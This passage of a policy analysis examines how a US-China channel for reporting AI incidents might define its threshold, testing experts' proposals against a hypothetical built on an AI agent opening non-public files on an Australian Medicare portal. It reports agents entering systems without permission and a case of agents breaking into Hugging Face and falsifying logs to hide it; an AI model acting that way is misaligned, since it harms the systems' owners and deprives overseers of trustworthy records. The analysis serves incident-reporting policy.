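Bessent did claim one result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. The promise is broader than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but because it was only spoken, officials have no wording to apply.

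### Three suggestions for a threshold

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text defined "incident", and gave a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as possible examples. Three specialists who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen summit suggested more definite answers.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought one likely trigger for a report would be an autonomous agent (an AI program that carries out tasks online by itself) gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Triolo's test depends on what the system did, which engineers can often establish from computer records before anyone knows the motive or the damage.

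However, they cannot always rely on those records. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Triolo's test is also so broad that, read literally, "either country" would require Washington to tell Beijing about this case, in which one American company's software attacked another American company.

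Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, for instance if an AI system accidentally launched a cyberattack and forced a hospital to close. Officials in both countries already know how to write a rule based on severity, since the Pentagon's safety standard and China's workplace rules both grade harm that way. But near misses would go unreported, and when harm did occur, the first report would arrive after the other government had started drawing its own conclusions.

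Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Applying this distinction requires knowing the cause, and it leaves out systems that misbehave after release or in military service. A government would not report an attack it had ordered, though it might report one by criminals or terrorists. Sisson's earlier paper for the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had used "accidental" to mean an unauthorized act by a government's own people. VOA's translation of the story from Mandarin may explain the difference.

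The table applies the three tests to four events, of which the first resembles the Australian case below.

| Event | Triolo: unauthorized access | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test opens files on a foreign health portal | Report | Probably no report | Report |
| A released agent shuts down a foreign hospital by mistake | Report | Report | Unclear |
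| Two uncrewed warships collide | No report | Report if the damage is serious | Unclear |
| A warning system falsely reports a nuclear attack, and an officer disbelieves it | No report | No report | Unclear, but urgent if nuclear command is affected |

The last row resembles the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the sort of failure strategists would most want to hear about. Two of the three tests don't cover it. Sisson's answer comes from a separate suggestion, that both leaders should quickly hear of any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. Sisson and the other two were giving a reporter examples, not drafting an agreement.

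Whatever the threshold, each government would have to learn of an incident before it could report it to the other. Triolo said that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Those staff could work in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

Choosing an institution to handle reports may be hard. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and concludes that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for risk-reduction diplomacy with China. It describes a similar problem in Beijing, where several ministries, the internet regulator, the security services and the armed forces all have a stake. A company with a problem to report might therefore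 not know which agency to contact.

### The Medicare portal

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or worsen a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. A recent case in Australia provides some material for such scenarios.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Australia is an American ally, and no crisis followed. Suppose the portal had instead belonged to China's health insurance system and everything else had happened on the same dates.

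The event became reportable as a **model failure** in June, when the agent entered somewhere it had no permission to be, assuming nobody had told it to go there. OpenAI was best placed to recognise the failure but did not know about it until August, so that is the earliest it could have told Washington and Washington could have told Beijing.

Whether a report in September would have been prompt depends on whether the delay is counted from the event or from its discovery. By the first measure, OpenAI was already late when it learned of the event. It then took between ten days and almost six weeks to tell Australia, depending on when in August it found out. It may have needed that time to work out what the agent had done. A message to Beijing would also have had to pass through at least one American agency, since a company would probably hesitate to contact a Chinese ministry directly about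 a break-in.

If the incident is treated as **an organizational breakdown**, Washington would report that OpenAI took at least a month to notice it. Beijing would want to know why, and whether other agents had entered other Chinese systems in the meantime. This might well be the most useful information in the exchange, because it would help Chinese officials judge whether to expect more intrusions. Washington would also be most reluctant to send it, since it would tell a rival where a leading American company's monitoring was weak. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

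A reliable account of the organization's role would also take longer. The NTSB needed 20 months to trace the Uber crash to a poor safety culture, even with legal powers and a wrecked car to examine. An honest report in August could have included the monitoring failure but probably not its cause.

If the case is treated as **unintended escalation**, the danger would begin when Chinese security staff found the intrusion and took it for the work of American intelligence. That would be a reasonable guess, because intelligence services secretly open foreign governments' files. If the staff found it in June, Beijing rather than Washington would send the first message through the channel, asking about the intrusion about two months before OpenAI had an answer. Washington could truthfully reply only that it knew nothing about it, which it would also say if its spies were responsible.

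The Hugging Face attack shows that a victim can learn of an attack before the company whose agents caused it. By OpenAI's account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until four days later that its own agents had probably been responsible. A delay like that could matter far more during a standoff over Taiwan than it does between two American companies.

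Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction. But he wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

If the channel were only for warnings from the country whose system misbehaved, it would have carried nothing from June until at least August, the period when a misunderstanding was most likely. It would work better if either side could ask a question and the other had to start looking for the answer within hours. It would also help if the American officials on duty knew whom to call at any hour at each major AI company.

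### What "incident" leaves open

A government that reports an "accident" is claiming that nobody meant the event to happen, and it may have to do so before it knows whether that is true. In August, OpenAI might not yet have known whether an outsider had steered the agent towards the portal. If Washington had told Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and then found that someone had caused it deliberately, Beijing would have had good reason to doubt the next message.

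A government that reports an "incident" rather than an "accident" only has to state that something happened, and the other government can accept the report without accepting any explanation. China and the United States never agreed on whether the balloon of 2023 had strayed by accident, but both acknowledged that a Chinese balloon had crossed American territory. The same breadth helped the 1972 naval agreement, because some of the dangerous encounters it dealt with were deliberate harassment, which rules limited to accidents would have left out.

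"Incident" is also easier to translate. The usual Chinese word for it, *shijian* (事件), means an event, without the assumptions about blame that come with *shigu* or *yiwai*.

But this only postpones the question of intent, which the other government most wants answered and which Sisson's two categories raise again. A sensible procedure would allow for the delay by first reporting what can be known quickly: which system was involved, what it opened or damaged, and whether it was still running. An explanation of the cause would follow, with evidence such as the error logs that Sun Chenghao wanted the two militaries to share. Crash investigators already work this way, as the NTSB did after the Uber crash.

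"Incident" also has no lower limit. If officials forwarded everything that would qualify for the AI Incident Database, soon nobody would read the reports. Bessent's "serious" implies a limit but doesn't specify it. The best starting point is probably Triolo's test, limited to government systems and essential services in the other country, combined with Chan's test for serious harm. That would have covered the Medicare portal as soon as anyone on either side noticed, without requiring them to decide first what kind of failure it was. Ship collisions and false attack warnings would still need an arrangement between the two militaries.

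If Washington reported the intrusion before Beijing found it, Chinese officials would have some evidence that it was not espionage, even if the report did not mention intent. A spy who has got into a foreign health system undetected has no reason to tell the victim. The same report would be much weaker evidence if it came after Beijing had complained.
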